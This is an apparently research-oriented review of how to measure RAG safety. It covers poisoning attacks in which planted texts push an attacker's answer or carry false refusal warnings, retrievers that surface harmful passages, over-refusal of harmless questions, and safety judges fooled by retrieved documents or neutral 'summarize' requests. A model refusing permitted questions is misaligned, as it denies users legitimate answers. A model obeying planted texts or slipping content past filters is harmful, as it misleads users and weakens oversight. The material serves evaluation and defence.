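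Whether a defense appears to work can depend on how outputs are counted. TrustRAG filters out suspicious documents and asks the model to weigh the rest against its own knowledge. It had no effect by the program's count, since 60 outputs still contained the attacker's answer. But the judge found that the number of outputs endorsing that answer fell from 35 to 11. A simpler defense, which tells the model to be careful with unreliable evidence, raised that number to 61.

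### What a test misses when it assumes retrieval

Many tests put the planted text directly into the context. This measures P(used | retrieved), which is useful for comparing generators but overstates the risk to a whole system if its retriever often misses the text. If a generator uses the text 60% of the time it is retrieved and the retriever finds it for half of the questions, the planted text causes harm for 30% of questions.

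In *SafeRAG*, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 100 questions about Chinese news. They inserted texts at three points: in the collection, among the retrieved documents, and among the documents left after a filter. The texts repeated part of the answer, contradicted accurate documents, carried advertisements, or gave false safety warnings that told the model to refuse. Contradictions, advertisements and warnings had the least effect when planted in the collection and the most when inserted after the filter. The retriever missed about half of the repetitive texts planted in the collection.

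That figure may not apply to larger collections. In the part of the dataset on contradictions, each question comes with two accurate texts and one planted text, and the retriever returns two texts by default. If it searched only those three, picking two at random would include the planted text two thirds of the time.

When Liang and colleagues inserted the planted text directly, they put it first and removed the lowest-ranked accurate document to make room. With only two documents in the context, the model lost half of its accurate evidence. This loss or the text's position may explain some of the gap between the insertion points.

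Their measure of retrieval combines two results in one score:

retrieval accuracy = (recall of accurate texts + 1 − recall of planted texts) / 2

Recall of planted texts and recall of evidence are more informative separately than combined into one score. A retriever that finds 90% of both scores 50%, and so does one that finds 10% of both, although the first exposes the generator to nearly every planted text and the second leaves it with almost no evidence.

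The results for generators can mislead in a similar way to those for Gemma-7B. The false safety warnings never succeeded against ChatGLM-6B, a small model, but they usually succeeded against GPT-4, which scored 0.16 for resisting them. ChatGLM-6B was not robust in general, since it had the lowest scores of all eight models for resisting contradictions and advertisements. It may have resisted the warnings because it failed to follow the instruction in them.

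### When the retriever nearly always finds the text

Attackers aim their texts at particular questions, so a far larger collection doesn't necessarily protect a system. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks on collections with millions of texts. They kept only questions where the system did not already give the attacker's answer before the attack. This screening makes the last term of the formula close to zero, so they could attribute nearly every success to the planted texts.

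They report attack success next to an F1 score for retrieval, which combines precision and recall. Some attacks have a perfect F1 score, which is possible only if the researchers planted as many texts per question as the system retrieved, namely five. In that case, F1 is simply the share of the retrieved texts that were planted. The researchers also repeated the tests after adding 5 or 30 accurate texts per question to the collection. These are the results of two attacks on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator:

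| Accurate texts added per question | PoisonedRAG: planted share | PoisonedRAG: success | CorruptRAG-AK: planted share | CorruptRAG-AK: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 62% | 95% | 88% |
| 5 | 48% | 11% | 40% | 50% |
| 30 | 19% | 3% | 17% | 20% |

In the original collection, assuming that the planted texts were retrieved would have caused little error, because they filled nearly the whole context. The retriever returned the two attacks' texts about equally often, so the 26-point gap in the attacks' success came from how the generator used those texts.

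The table also shows that whether the model uses planted texts depends on which other documents the retriever returns. Adding five accurate texts halved PoisonedRAG's share of the context. Its success rate fell to 11%, whereas a proportional fall would have left it at 31%. The accurate texts took places in the context and also gave the model evidence against the planted ones. A test that fills the context with planted texts removes this competition. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote the additional texts to match the questions closely, so ordinary accurate documents would probably protect a system less.

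P(retrieved) in the formula should be the share of questions for which the retriever returned at least one planted text, because a single one can be enough for the attack to succeed. F1 cannot be used instead. With five accurate texts added, CorruptRAG-AK succeeded for 50% of questions although only 40% of the retrieved texts were planted, and dividing 50% by 40% would give an impossible use rate of 125%.

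Zhang and colleagues also gave the same retrieved texts to ten generators. One attack succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 65% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. The retriever can't explain this gap, because both models received the same texts.

TrustRAG did well in this benchmark too, lowering PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 5%. However, it often discarded every retrieved text, including harmless ones. When this happens, planted documents don't reach the model, as with a broken retriever, but the system also loses the benefit of RAG.

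### Testing the retriever alone

BehnamGhader and colleagues ran the reverse of a fixed-context test by leaving out the generator and measuring how often retrievers return harmful passages for harmful requests. In this test the user wants the harmful document, so no attacker has to deceive anyone.

They had a model without strong safeguards write one document for each of the 520 harmful requests, split the documents into 1,796 short passages, and mixed these with Wikipedia passages. They also ran each retriever on two sets of harmless questions. The table gives the share of questions for which a relevant passage was in the top five:

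| Retriever | Harmful requests | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 34.4% | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| Contriever | 71.9% | 66.5% | 73.1% |
| Promptriever | 78.1% | 73.9% | 80.2% |
| LLM2Vec | 81.9% | 75.9% | 81.1% |
| NV-Embed | 78.5% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| BGE-en-icl | 78.5% | 80.7% | 83.7% |

The four retrievers built on language models beat the two older ones on both harmless and harmful questions. When a request is harmful, a retriever that is better at finding what the user asked for makes the system less safe. LLM2Vec and Promptriever are built on models with safety training, but that training did not carry over to retrieval.

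A retriever's performance on the harmless sets is only loosely related to how often it finds the harmful passages, though. DPR and Contriever tied on Natural Questions, but Contriever found the harmful passages about twice as often. DPR's training included both harmless sets, which may have improved its results there without helping it find other kinds of text.

The absolute rates may also be too high. Each harmful document was a direct response to its request, while a real collection might contain no document that fits the request so closely. Earlier work also suggests that models may favor text written by other models. The passages average only about 85 tokens, so a retrieved passage may contain only part of the instructions.

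*LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) uses the same test to score retrievers for safety, counting lower top-five accuracy as safer. On its own, this score favors retrievers that are bad at finding relevant passages. DPR would be the safest of the six retrievers, and one that returned random passages would be safer still. The score is meaningful only alongside accuracy on harmless questions, where a safe retriever should still do well.

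BehnamGhader and colleagues also passed the retrieved passages to generators. When Llama-3-8B was given ten passages, a safety judge flagged 67.1% of its answers as harmful. But the prompt instructed the model always to fulfil the request and banned common refusal phrases, so this rate does not show how often the model would give harmful answers with the same passages and an ordinary prompt.

In poisoning tests, a better retriever can make a system safer. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested 432 combinations of retriever, generator, collection and other settings. They recorded separately whether any planted text reached the context, whether the attack succeeded, and whether the model answered correctly or abstained. Compared with BM25, an embedding retriever returned planted texts 4.0 percentage points less often and lowered attack success by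 7.3 points. Each time a retriever avoids returning planted text, it can prevent at most one successful attack, so lower exposure probably explains no more than about 4 of the 7.3 points. The rest presumably came from better retrieval of accurate documents, since correct answers also rose by 9.8 points.

The results are consistent because the studies used different kinds of question. A better retriever returns more relevant documents, which for a harmless question are usually accurate and compete with the planted text. For a harmful request, the most relevant document is the harmful one. The size of the benefit in the poisoning study is also specific to its planted texts, which suited a keyword search.

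The choice of generator had the largest effect on attack success in that study. Averaged over the same retrieval settings, attacks succeeded 16.9 points more often against gpt-oss-120b than against Llama 4 Scout. Llama 4 Scout also abstained 8.0 points more often, so some of its apparent resistance came from not answering.

### Harmless questions among harmful documents

When a question is harmless, abstaining denies the user a useful answer. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces a benchmark, RAGRefuse, to measure this problem. It pairs harmless and harmful questions with sets of three, five or seven documents, in 15 patterns of harmless and harmful documents. For example, a question about how a clinician should evaluate chest pain might come with two ordinary medical texts and one about a forged medical certificate.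 The questions cover medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity, law, finance and a general category.

Over all patterns, Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. (The test set supposedly has 263 harmless and 232 harmful questions. Neither percentage is a possible share of 263, but both fit 232, so the two counts may be swapped or some answers may be missing.)

Llama's refusals varied in several ways:

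- **Number:** Llama seldom refused when all the documents were harmless, and refused more often as the number of harmful ones grew. With the same pattern, going from three documents to seven added roughly 20% to 25% more refusals.
- **Arrangement:** Some mixtures, such as one harmful document between two harmless ones, doubled the refusal rate.
- **Domain:** Llama refused chemistry questions most often, followed by medical and legal ones. It refused least in cybersecurity and the general category.

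Qwen's few refusals were mainly in finance.

The evidence on arrangement is weak. Each pattern has only 33 test questions, about half of them harmless, so the margin of error for a single pattern can exceed 20 points. The effect of the number of harmful documents is also hard to separate from the effect of prompt length, because seven documents make a longer prompt than three. Comparing seven harmless documents with three would show how much length contributes.

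A more serious confound is missing information. The prompt told the models to use only the documents, and each harmful document replaced a harmless one that might have contained the answer. When all the documents are harmful, even a model with no safety training might correctly reply that the documents do not answer the question. The judge's definition of an indirect refusal includes replies that the question cannot be answered, so the judge would count some of these correct replies as over-refusals.

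This could matter a lot for Llama. In Setiawan's experiment with a similar instruction, the same model attempted less than 4% of harmless questions when the passages lacked the answer. Replacing the harmful documents with harmless ones that also lack the answer would show how much of the 53.4% is a reaction to harm. It would also help to label safety refusals and missing-information refusals separately, as Indira Saravanan and Fraser do, if the judge can tell the two apart.

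Whatever their cause, these refusals would look like an improvement in a test with harmful questions only. The following figures are invented:

| Documents in the context | Harmful questions refused | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| All harmless | 60% | 5% |
| Some harmful | 80% | 50% |

The harmful documents make the model worse at telling harmful questions from harmless ones, as the gap between its refusal rates shrinks from 55 points to 30. A researcher without the last column would instead conclude that the documents had made the model safer, because they cut the rate of harmful answers from 40% to 20%, assuming that every harmful question the model does not refuse gets a harmful answer. The false warnings in SafeRAG would mislead the researcher in the same way, because a model that obeys them refuses harmful questions as well as harmless ones.

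A test with only harmless questions has the opposite fault. Maskey and colleagues developed a method that shifts a model's internal activity towards the pattern it shows when it answers harmless questions. It lowered Llama's over-refusal rate from 53.4% to 4.3% and Qwen's to zero, although they tuned it on part of the test set. They say it preserves legitimate refusals, but their results table covers only harmless questions, on which a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score.

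## How retrieved documents affect the safety judges

Most of the harm rates in these experiments come from a safety judge, which is also a language model. If retrieved documents can change how a generator answers, they can also change how a judge labels the answer. They can affect the judge directly, when the test software passes it the generator's whole prompt, or indirectly, by making the generator's answers longer or more factual.

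A judge can create a false difference between two conditions only if its error rates differ between them, though a judge with the same error rates in both can still shrink a real difference.

### How unequal errors create a false effect

The harm rate that a judge reports depends on three quantities:

measured rate = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the true share of harmful answers, m is the share of harmful answers that the judge misses, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30% of questions with or without documents, but the judge misses more of them when they sound like an encyclopedia:

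| Condition | True rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 30% | 10% | 5% | 30.5% |
| With documents | 30% | 40% | 5% | 21.5% |

The documents seem to have lowered the harm rate by 9 points, although they had no effect on it. Even if they had raised the true rate to 40%, the measured rate would be 27.0%, and the test would still show a fall.

Extra false alarms have the opposite effect, making the rise in harm look larger. Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 as a filter on the answers of their eight models and compared its labels with GPT-4o's scores. It wrongly flagged 7% to 9% of answers when the models had only the request, and 21% to 25% when they had fetched a web page. The harm rates based on GPT-4o's scores were 24.6% and 46.4%, a rise of 22 points. By the formula, the rates based on Llama Guard's labels would have been about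 27% and 54%, a rise of 27 points.

Some of these false alarms may be defensible. On GPT-4o's scale, an answer that gives a warning or some general information counts as harmless, and models probably write more such answers when they have a page on the subject.

### The same answer judged twice

She and her colleagues tested directly whether documents change a judge's verdict. Their five judges were Meta's Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which received the same labelling instructions.

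The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions and used BM25 to find five Wikipedia passages for each. They treated the passages as harmless and pasted them with the question into a standard RAG prompt. Each judge labelled the question alone and then the whole prompt.

In the test on answers, eight generators produced 54,179 answers to the RAG prompts. The judge labelled each answer twice, once after the plain question and once after the full prompt with its documents. Because the answer was identical both times and the judge was instructed to assess only the answer, any change in the verdict was attributable to the judge.

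| What the judge labelled | Verdicts that changed | Range across judges | Changes from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.9% | 3% to 24% | 72% |
| Answers | 8.4% | 5% to 15% | 64% |

All the questions were harmful, so a change from right to wrong means the judge switched to labelling a harmful question safe. The average miss rate rose by about 7 points, and Llama Guard 4 accounts for roughly half of that rise. It changed 24% of its verdicts, about 90% of them in the wrong direction, so its miss rate rose by 19 points.

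The answers had no labels, so the researchers read 30 changed verdicts for each judge. The share of these changes that were errors ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4. The documents therefore corrected more of Llama Guard 3's verdicts than they made wrong, although a sample of 30 has a margin of error of about 17 points. If 64% of the changes across all judges were errors and the rest were corrections, the documents lowered accuracy on answers by only about 2.4 points.

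The researchers conclude that retrieved documents often make judges miss harmful answers they had previously flagged, but verdicts changed in both directions. Of the 200 changed verdicts the researchers read, including 50 on answers to harmless questions, 93 went from safe to unsafe and 107 from unsafe to safe. Of the 200 changes, 127 were errors, so at least 20 must have been new false alarms. When changes in the two directions nearly balance, the overall harm rate may barely move even though many individual verdicts change.

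The share of changed verdicts also caps how far a harm rate can move. For answers, the cap is about 15 points with GPT-oss-20B, the least stable judge. An error of that size could not explain the large gaps between oracle and on-topic documents in the four-condition benchmark, but it could easily create a false effect of a few points or hide a real one.

### What makes a verdict change

Most of the changes appeared with a single document. With GPT-oss-20B, 12.4% of verdicts on answers changed with one document and 15.5% with eight. For the other judges, the increase was at most 1.5 percentage points. She et al. infer that length is probably not the main cause. However, they added the RAG prompt's instruction along with the first document and did not test it without documents, so its wording may have caused some of the changes.

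The number of documents mattered more for the direction of the label changes. When Llama Guard 4 labelled questions, 55.1% of its label changes were errors with one document and 94.7% were errors with ten. If the judge sees the documents, a researcher who tests whether more documents make a system less safe could therefore also be changing how lenient the judge is.

The relevance of the retrieved passages affected the judges less than it affected the generators that Nawal and colleagues tested. When She and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with random ones and kept the answers the same, the share of changed verdicts fell by only 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points for four of the judges. When the judges assessed questions, two of them changed their verdicts more often with random passages than with retrieved ones. Replacing BM25 with Contriever, an embedding retriever, reduced the changes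 for most judges, but many verdicts still changed.

The researchers also added documents to 1,569 harmless questions of a kind that judges often flag by mistake. About 14% of the verdicts changed, but only a third of the changes were errors. So when judges labelled questions, documents made them more lenient in general, and they wrongly flagged fewer harmless questions but missed more harmful ones. The researchers suggest that judges may associate encyclopedic text with safe content, or default to "safe" when the input is complicated.

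Two attempted fixes helped only a little. More reasoning before the verdict reduced GPT-oss-120B's verdict changes by about 0.5 points for questions and 1.5 points for answers, but GPT-oss-20B often ran out of tokens while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. Instructing the judges to ignore the documents reduced changes for all five judges on answers and for three on questions. However, for four of the five, it raised the share of changes on questions that were errors.

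### When only the answer differs

Keeping documents out of the judge's prompt doesn't make its errors equal across conditions, because the answers still differ. In one experiment, researchers had generators write a second set of answers from random documents. All five judges gave more stable verdicts on these than on the answers written from relevant documents, even when the judge's prompt included random documents for both sets. The researchers think the answers written from random documents were more obviously safe or unsafe. This fits the four-condition benchmark, where many answers written from random documents said only that the information was missing.

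An answer's style alone can also change how often a judge misses harm. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite answers as bullet points, news or stories. People who labelled the rewritten answers agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. These are the shares of harmful answers that four judges missed:

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
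|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The sample had only 50 harmful answers, so each answer accounts for 2 percentage points. News is probably the closest of these styles to an answer drawn from Wikipedia, and it made little difference to the last three judges. That is mildly reassuring for the four-condition benchmark, which used Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and a smaller ShieldGemma. But an answer written from documents differs in more than style, since it may also contain more facts, more caveats or a longer discussion of the subject.

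### Disagreement among three judges

Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured how far those three judges agreed, using Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers are safe, because two judges who rarely flag anything will usually agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Llama Guard flagged about 14% of responses and WildGuard about 20%, so they would agree on 72% of responses if their verdicts were unrelated. Their kappa was 0.66, which corresponds to agreement on about 90%.

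ShieldGemma's kappas with the other two judges were 0.48 and 0.47. Each corresponds to agreement on roughly 85% of responses, mostly that a response is safe. Of the responses that at least one judge in the pair flagged, both flagged only about 40%.

The judges' overall flag rates were fairly similar, but they differed widely by subject:

| Subject | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | At least two judges |
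|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% | 21.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% | 17.4% |

Of 400 responses about fraud, ShieldGemma flagged one and WildGuard flagged 65. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content, none of which clearly covers fraud.

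This makes the majority vote stricter for some subjects than for others. To count as unsafe, a response about assault needs flags from any two of three active judges, while a response about fraud needs, in practice, flags from both Llama Guard and WildGuard. If retrieved documents mainly help a model answer questions about fraud, the vote will capture less of the increase in unsafe responses than if they mainly help with assault.

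Indira Saravanan and Fraser also plotted each judge's results separately and found broadly the same pattern across models and conditions, so the main trends don't depend on one judge. But judges can make the same errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels, found that the judges' accuracy varied with the model that wrote the answer and that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

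### Harmful content in an answer labelled safe

The safety judges applied general lists of harms without a reference answer, so they had to identify the dangerous detail themselves. Claude had a reference answer when it produced the benchmark's correct-answer rates.

A calm historical account that names the right material can match the reference and still look safe to the safety judges. The judges may also treat an "educational purposes" disclaimer as a sign of responsible discussion.

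Not every label of this kind is a mistake, because the reference answers came from public Wikipedia articles and people could reasonably disagree about whether repeating a fact from them is harmful. The kappa between the correct-answer labels and WildGuard's labels was 0.67, almost the same as the kappa between WildGuard and Llama Guard. The correct-answer labels and WildGuard's labels overlap a good deal, but neither set can replace the other.

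The safety judges probably understate harm more in some conditions than in others. An oracle document gives the generator precise facts in neutral prose, so answers that convey harmful content in a harmless tone should be most common in the oracle condition. If so, the judges understate harm most in that condition, which is also where harm is greatest.

### A verdict that follows the request

A judge can also rely on the question more than on the text it is supposed to assess. Nawal and colleagues tested whether Llama Guard 3 could block a dangerous combination of request and web page before the generator wrote anything. They put the request in the user's turn and the page in the assistant's turn, where the judge would normally find an answer. They then replaced each harmful request with a neutral one to summarize the page and list its main points. These are the shares that Llama Guard flagged:

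| Request | Pages | Request alone | Page alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Opposing (281) | 96.8% | 37.0% | 83.3% |
| Harmful | Enabling (296) | 97.3% | 53.7% | 88.9% |
| Harmful | All (577) | 97.1% | 45.6% | 86.1% |
| Neutral | All (577) | 0.0% | 45.6% | 35.0% |

The last two rows used the same pages, but the neutral request cut the flag rate from 86.1% to 35.0%. The judge flagged none of 488 pairs of harmless questions and Wikipedia pages, so it wasn't flagging everything. With harmful requests, the judge was less accurate when it saw the page as well as the request than when it saw the request alone.

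The 35.0% is only partly a failure, because summarizing a page of warnings is harmless. But Llama Guard flagged only 42.2% of the enabling pages when they came with the neutral request, so a user could get summaries of many dangerous pages past this filter.

The test gave Llama Guard pages in place of answers, so it also provides some evidence of how Llama Guard judges answers. It flagged 83.3% of the opposing pages when they appeared below a harmful request, although these pages mostly warn or argue against the act. Llama Guard might also flag cautious answers about dangerous subjects, which would help explain its many false alarms on answers written after a model fetched a page.

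The format of the judge's input also seems to matter. In the table, Llama Guard flagged 37.0% of 281 opposing pages, or about 104, when they were presented without a request. In a separate test of pages on their own, it flagged only 60 of 320 opposing pages, a set that includes those 281. Its verdicts must have differed on at least 44 pages, presumably because the two tests presented them differently.

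These results make it important to show the judge the original request in every condition. If a search agent turns a harmful question into a milder query, or a user's last message only asks for a summary, a judge given only that wording and the answer could miss the harm.

### How to keep the judge's errors from passing for an effect

The simplest protection is to give the judge only the original question and the answer, in the same format for every condition. This removes the direct influence of the documents, which neither extra reasoning nor a warning in the prompt could do. However, an answer such as "the second method in the first document would work" may look harmless without the document, so a person should check answers that refer to the documents.

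The judge should also not know which condition an answer came from. Hiding the condition's name is not enough, because some answers reveal it by mentioning the documents or a web address. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, two people rescored 400 answers without being told the model or condition, but some answers in the Agent arm explicitly refer to the fetched page. An experimenter can remove standard opening phrases by a fixed rule, as long as this doesn't change the substance of the answer.

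Human labels are the best check on the remaining errors, and they have to cover each condition separately. Nawal and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rescore about 800 answers, and its labels differed from GPT-4o's on whether 65 of them were harmful. GPT-4o gave the harsher rating in about half of these cases, which the researchers take as a sign that neither model is stricter overall. But GPT-4o could still be harsher in one condition and more lenient in another. The researchers report similar agreement for the Agent and DEFER arms, with kappas of 0.895 and 0.878, but no separate figure for Control, the baseline for their main results.

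The labelled sample should include answers that the judge called safe, since that is where its misses are. It also needs enough harmful answers. With 50 in a condition, an estimated miss rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Once the experimenter has error rates for each condition, rearranging the earlier formula gives a corrected harm rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

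In the invented example, the condition with documents had a measured rate of 21.5%, a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The correction gives 16.5 / 55, or 30%, which is the true rate.

Finally, the experimenter should report separately how many answers convey the harmful content and how many the safety judge flags. If documents increase only the first number, the judge may be missing harm in answers written from documents. If they increase only the second, the judge may be wrongly flagging more answers, or the model may be engaging with harmful requests without giving the specific content, as Qwen seems to have done with on-topic documents. Reading a sample of the answers on which the two measures differ would help distinguish these explanations.

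## Designing a controlled test, step by step

Every experiment described so far has some confound, which one more condition would usually have removed. An and colleagues changed the instruction along with the documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied one oracle document but usually three on-topic ones. The design below, which is a synthesis of these studies and not a published protocol, adds the missing conditions.

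### Six arms and two instructions

The same generator answers the same questions in six arms:

| Arm | What the generator reads with the question | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No documents | Ordinary |
| Empty | An empty list of documents | RAG |
| Random | Five random documents | RAG |
| On-topic | Five on-topic documents | RAG |
| Oracle | The on-topic documents, with the oracle document in place of one of them | RAG |
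| Live | The top five documents from the live retriever | RAG |

The five arms with a RAG instruction each run twice, once with a strict instruction to use only the documents and once with a permissive one that also allows the model to use its own knowledge. In the strict version of the Empty arm, the model has no documents and should always decline, so any answers show how far it ignores the instruction.

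Everything else in the prompt has to stay the same. Nawal and colleagues wrote their own agent software because ready-made frameworks can add text to the prompt, and they used the same safety prompt in every arm.

With 500 harmful and 500 harmless questions, the 11 versions produce 11,000 answers per generator. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used about 74 GPU-hours to produce and judge 6,920 answers from small models. At that rate, the test would take about 120 GPU-hours per generator. Adding more factors soon becomes impractical. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) studied eight RAG system settings, which had 30,720 possible combinations, and were able to run 167 of them.

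### Matching the documents

The documents should match the live system's in number and length. If that system normally gives the model five passages of 800 tokens, the Random, On-topic and Oracle arms should do the same, with lengths matched across the arms for each question.

The experimenter should choose the position of the oracle document at random for each question, then use that position for every model and both instructions. Document order can change many individual answers even when the average score barely changes. Cao and colleagues gave 11 models the same documents in three different orders and scored how stable their answers were. Every model scored above 80%, but a score of 90% on this measure still means about 11% of the answers switched between right and wrong.

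The on-topic document should be as similar as possible to the oracle document that replaces it. *RARE* (Zeng, Cao et al., 2025), a benchmark of harmless questions, deletes the answer from the relevant passage and leaves the rest unchanged. A safety test could do the same and fill the gap with a harmless sentence of equal length, so that the On-topic and Oracle arms differ by only a sentence or two. But a retriever would never return such an edited document, so part of the test should use unedited on-topic documents as a check.

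### Harmless questions in every arm

For each harmful question, the experimenter writes a harmless one that the same article answers, such as when someone invented a device or where an event took place. In the Oracle arm, the model reads the same text for both questions. If the model answers the harmless question but not the harmful one, poor reading is an unlikely explanation, as long as the two answers are about equally hard to find.

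A refusal of the harmless question is harder to interpret, because the article also contains harmful material that may have triggered the refusal. A second set of harmless questions would show whether the model can use articles that contain nothing dangerous.

The experimenter should set a minimum accuracy for this second set before the test, to avoid mistaking a model's poor reading for safety. In the study by An and colleagues, a minimum of 60% would have ruled out only Gemma-7B, since the other ten models scored at least 63.6%.

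Harmless questions also show whether a model obeys the strict instruction. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% of these questions correctly when given random documents, so it almost never answered from memory. Harmless questions in the On-topic arm would help show whether related documents make such a model answer from memory when random ones do not.

### What each difference measures

| Comparison | What it measures |
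|---|---|
| Empty minus Plain | The effect of the RAG instruction without any documents |
| Random minus Empty | The effect of adding documents, including their length |
| On-topic minus Random | The effect of the documents' subject |
| Oracle minus On-topic | The effect of having the answer in the context |
| Permissive minus strict, same documents | How much the restriction to documents holds back |
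| Harmful minus harmless, for any change above | Whether the change is specific to harmful questions |
| Live minus Plain | The total effect of RAG in this system |

The first four differences add up to the gap between the Plain and Oracle arms. Suppose that, with the permissive instruction, a model gives harmful answers to 6% of questions in the Plain arm, 9% in the Empty arm, 9% in the Random arm, 13% in the On-topic arm and 37% in the Oracle arm. Of the 31-point gap, 3 points come from the wording of the prompt, 4 from the subject of the documents and 24 from the presence of the answer in the documents. A study with only the Plain and Oracle arms would attribute all 31 points to the documents.

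These shares depend on the order in which the test adds each element. An instruction may matter more when there are documents for it to refer to, and the Empty arm can't show this. The experimenter can check for such effects by seeing whether the other differences are the same under both instructions. If the On-topic and Random arms differ greatly only under the permissive instruction, that would suggest that the documents lead the model to use its memory.

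Comparing harmful and harmless questions requires one measure that applies to both, such as the share of questions whose answers convey the reference content. If on-topic documents raise that share by 5 points for both kinds of question, the model has probably become more willing to answer in general. However, the share for harmless questions may already be near its maximum, with little room to rise.

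### Auditing the documents

Indira Saravanan and Fraser rechecked their other contexts but not the random ones, for which they relied on labels from when they built the benchmark. An audit should cover the exact text in every arm, including whatever the live retriever returns.

The auditors first break each reference answer into separate facts or steps. Two models from different developers then mark each one as stated, implied or missing in the documents, without being told which arm the documents belong to. The "implied" label is meant to flag documents that a model could repurpose. A person settles disagreements between the two models and reads a random sample of the cases where they agreed, since both may have missed the same thing.

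A judge may still overlook an answer that a determined reader would find. As a further check, the experimenter could ask each question to a model with its refusals removed, both with and without the on-topic documents. If it gets more answers right with them, the documents are leaking information. The outputs are dangerous, so few people should have access to them.

Even a few leaked answers can affect the result. If 5% of the on-topic contexts contain the answer and the generator passes it on 80% of the time, the harm rate in the On-topic arm rises by up to 4 percentage points, which would account for the whole effect of subject in the invented example above.

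### Comparing the arms question by question

Because every arm has the same questions, the experimenter can compare the two answers to each question instead of only comparing the overall rates. McNemar's test does this for results with two outcomes, such as safe and unsafe. It ignores the questions that had the same outcome in both arms and counts the changes in each direction:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

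Here b is the number of questions whose answers went from safe to unsafe, and c is the number whose answers went from unsafe to safe. If the two arms were equally safe, b and c should be about equal. With 500 questions, b = 50 and c = 25 would give χ² = 8.3 and p = 0.004. The harm rate would be 5 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 8.4.

The formula is an approximation that works only when there are a fair number of changes. The software library *evalci* (2026) switches to an exact version of the test when there are fewer than 25 changes, and reports an interval for the difference alongside the p-value.

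When a test has few questions, a large gap between models can easily be due to chance. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared two models on the same questions with complete, incomplete, conflicting and no context. With incomplete context, one model was 14.3 percentage points more accurate, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.39). These figures are consistent with a test of only 28 questions, where one model did better on 8 and the other on 4.

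### How many questions the test needs

The required number depends on how many answers change in each direction, not just on the net difference. With b and c now standing for the expected shares of questions, the number needed for 80% power at the 5% level is

n = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

If 10% of questions go from safe to unsafe and 5% go the other way, n is 469. A slightly simpler formula in Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives about 463, so roughly 470 is a sensible target. The number changes a great deal if more or fewer answers change, even when the net rise stays at 5 points:

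| Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 218 |
| 10% | 5% | 469 |
| 20% | 15% | 1,097 |

If results change on 15% of questions, a test with the 346 questions from the study by Indira Saravanan and Fraser could reliably detect a net change of about 5.8 points. That sample is more than large enough to detect the effect of an oracle document, but too small to detect a small effect of on-topic documents.

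Using different questions in each arm would be much less efficient. Such a test would need about 683 questions in each arm to detect a rise in the harm rate from 10% to 15%. Across 40 comparisons of models on public benchmarks, Kotawala found that the unpaired method needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Kotawala also warns against adapting the output of an ordinary sample-size calculator. Three of the five tools and formulas in that study gave about half the required number when the user applied a common correction for paired data.

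Testing several differences raises the chance of a false alarm. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested all 16 combinations of four RAG features on harmless questions. Of the eleven interactions between features, one had an interval that excluded zero. Chong rightly treats it as only suggestive, because eleven independent tests of nonexistent effects would produce at least one such result 43% of the time. A safety test should name its main comparisons in advance. If these are the first four in the table of differences, dividing the 5% significance level by four raises the number of questions needed from 469 to about 670.

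### Questions that share an article

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same article are not independent because they share an oracle document and often a subject that the model treats the same way. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that grouping questions by source passage tripled the standard error on one reading test and raised it by 10% on another.

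The usual adjustment multiplies the number of questions by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

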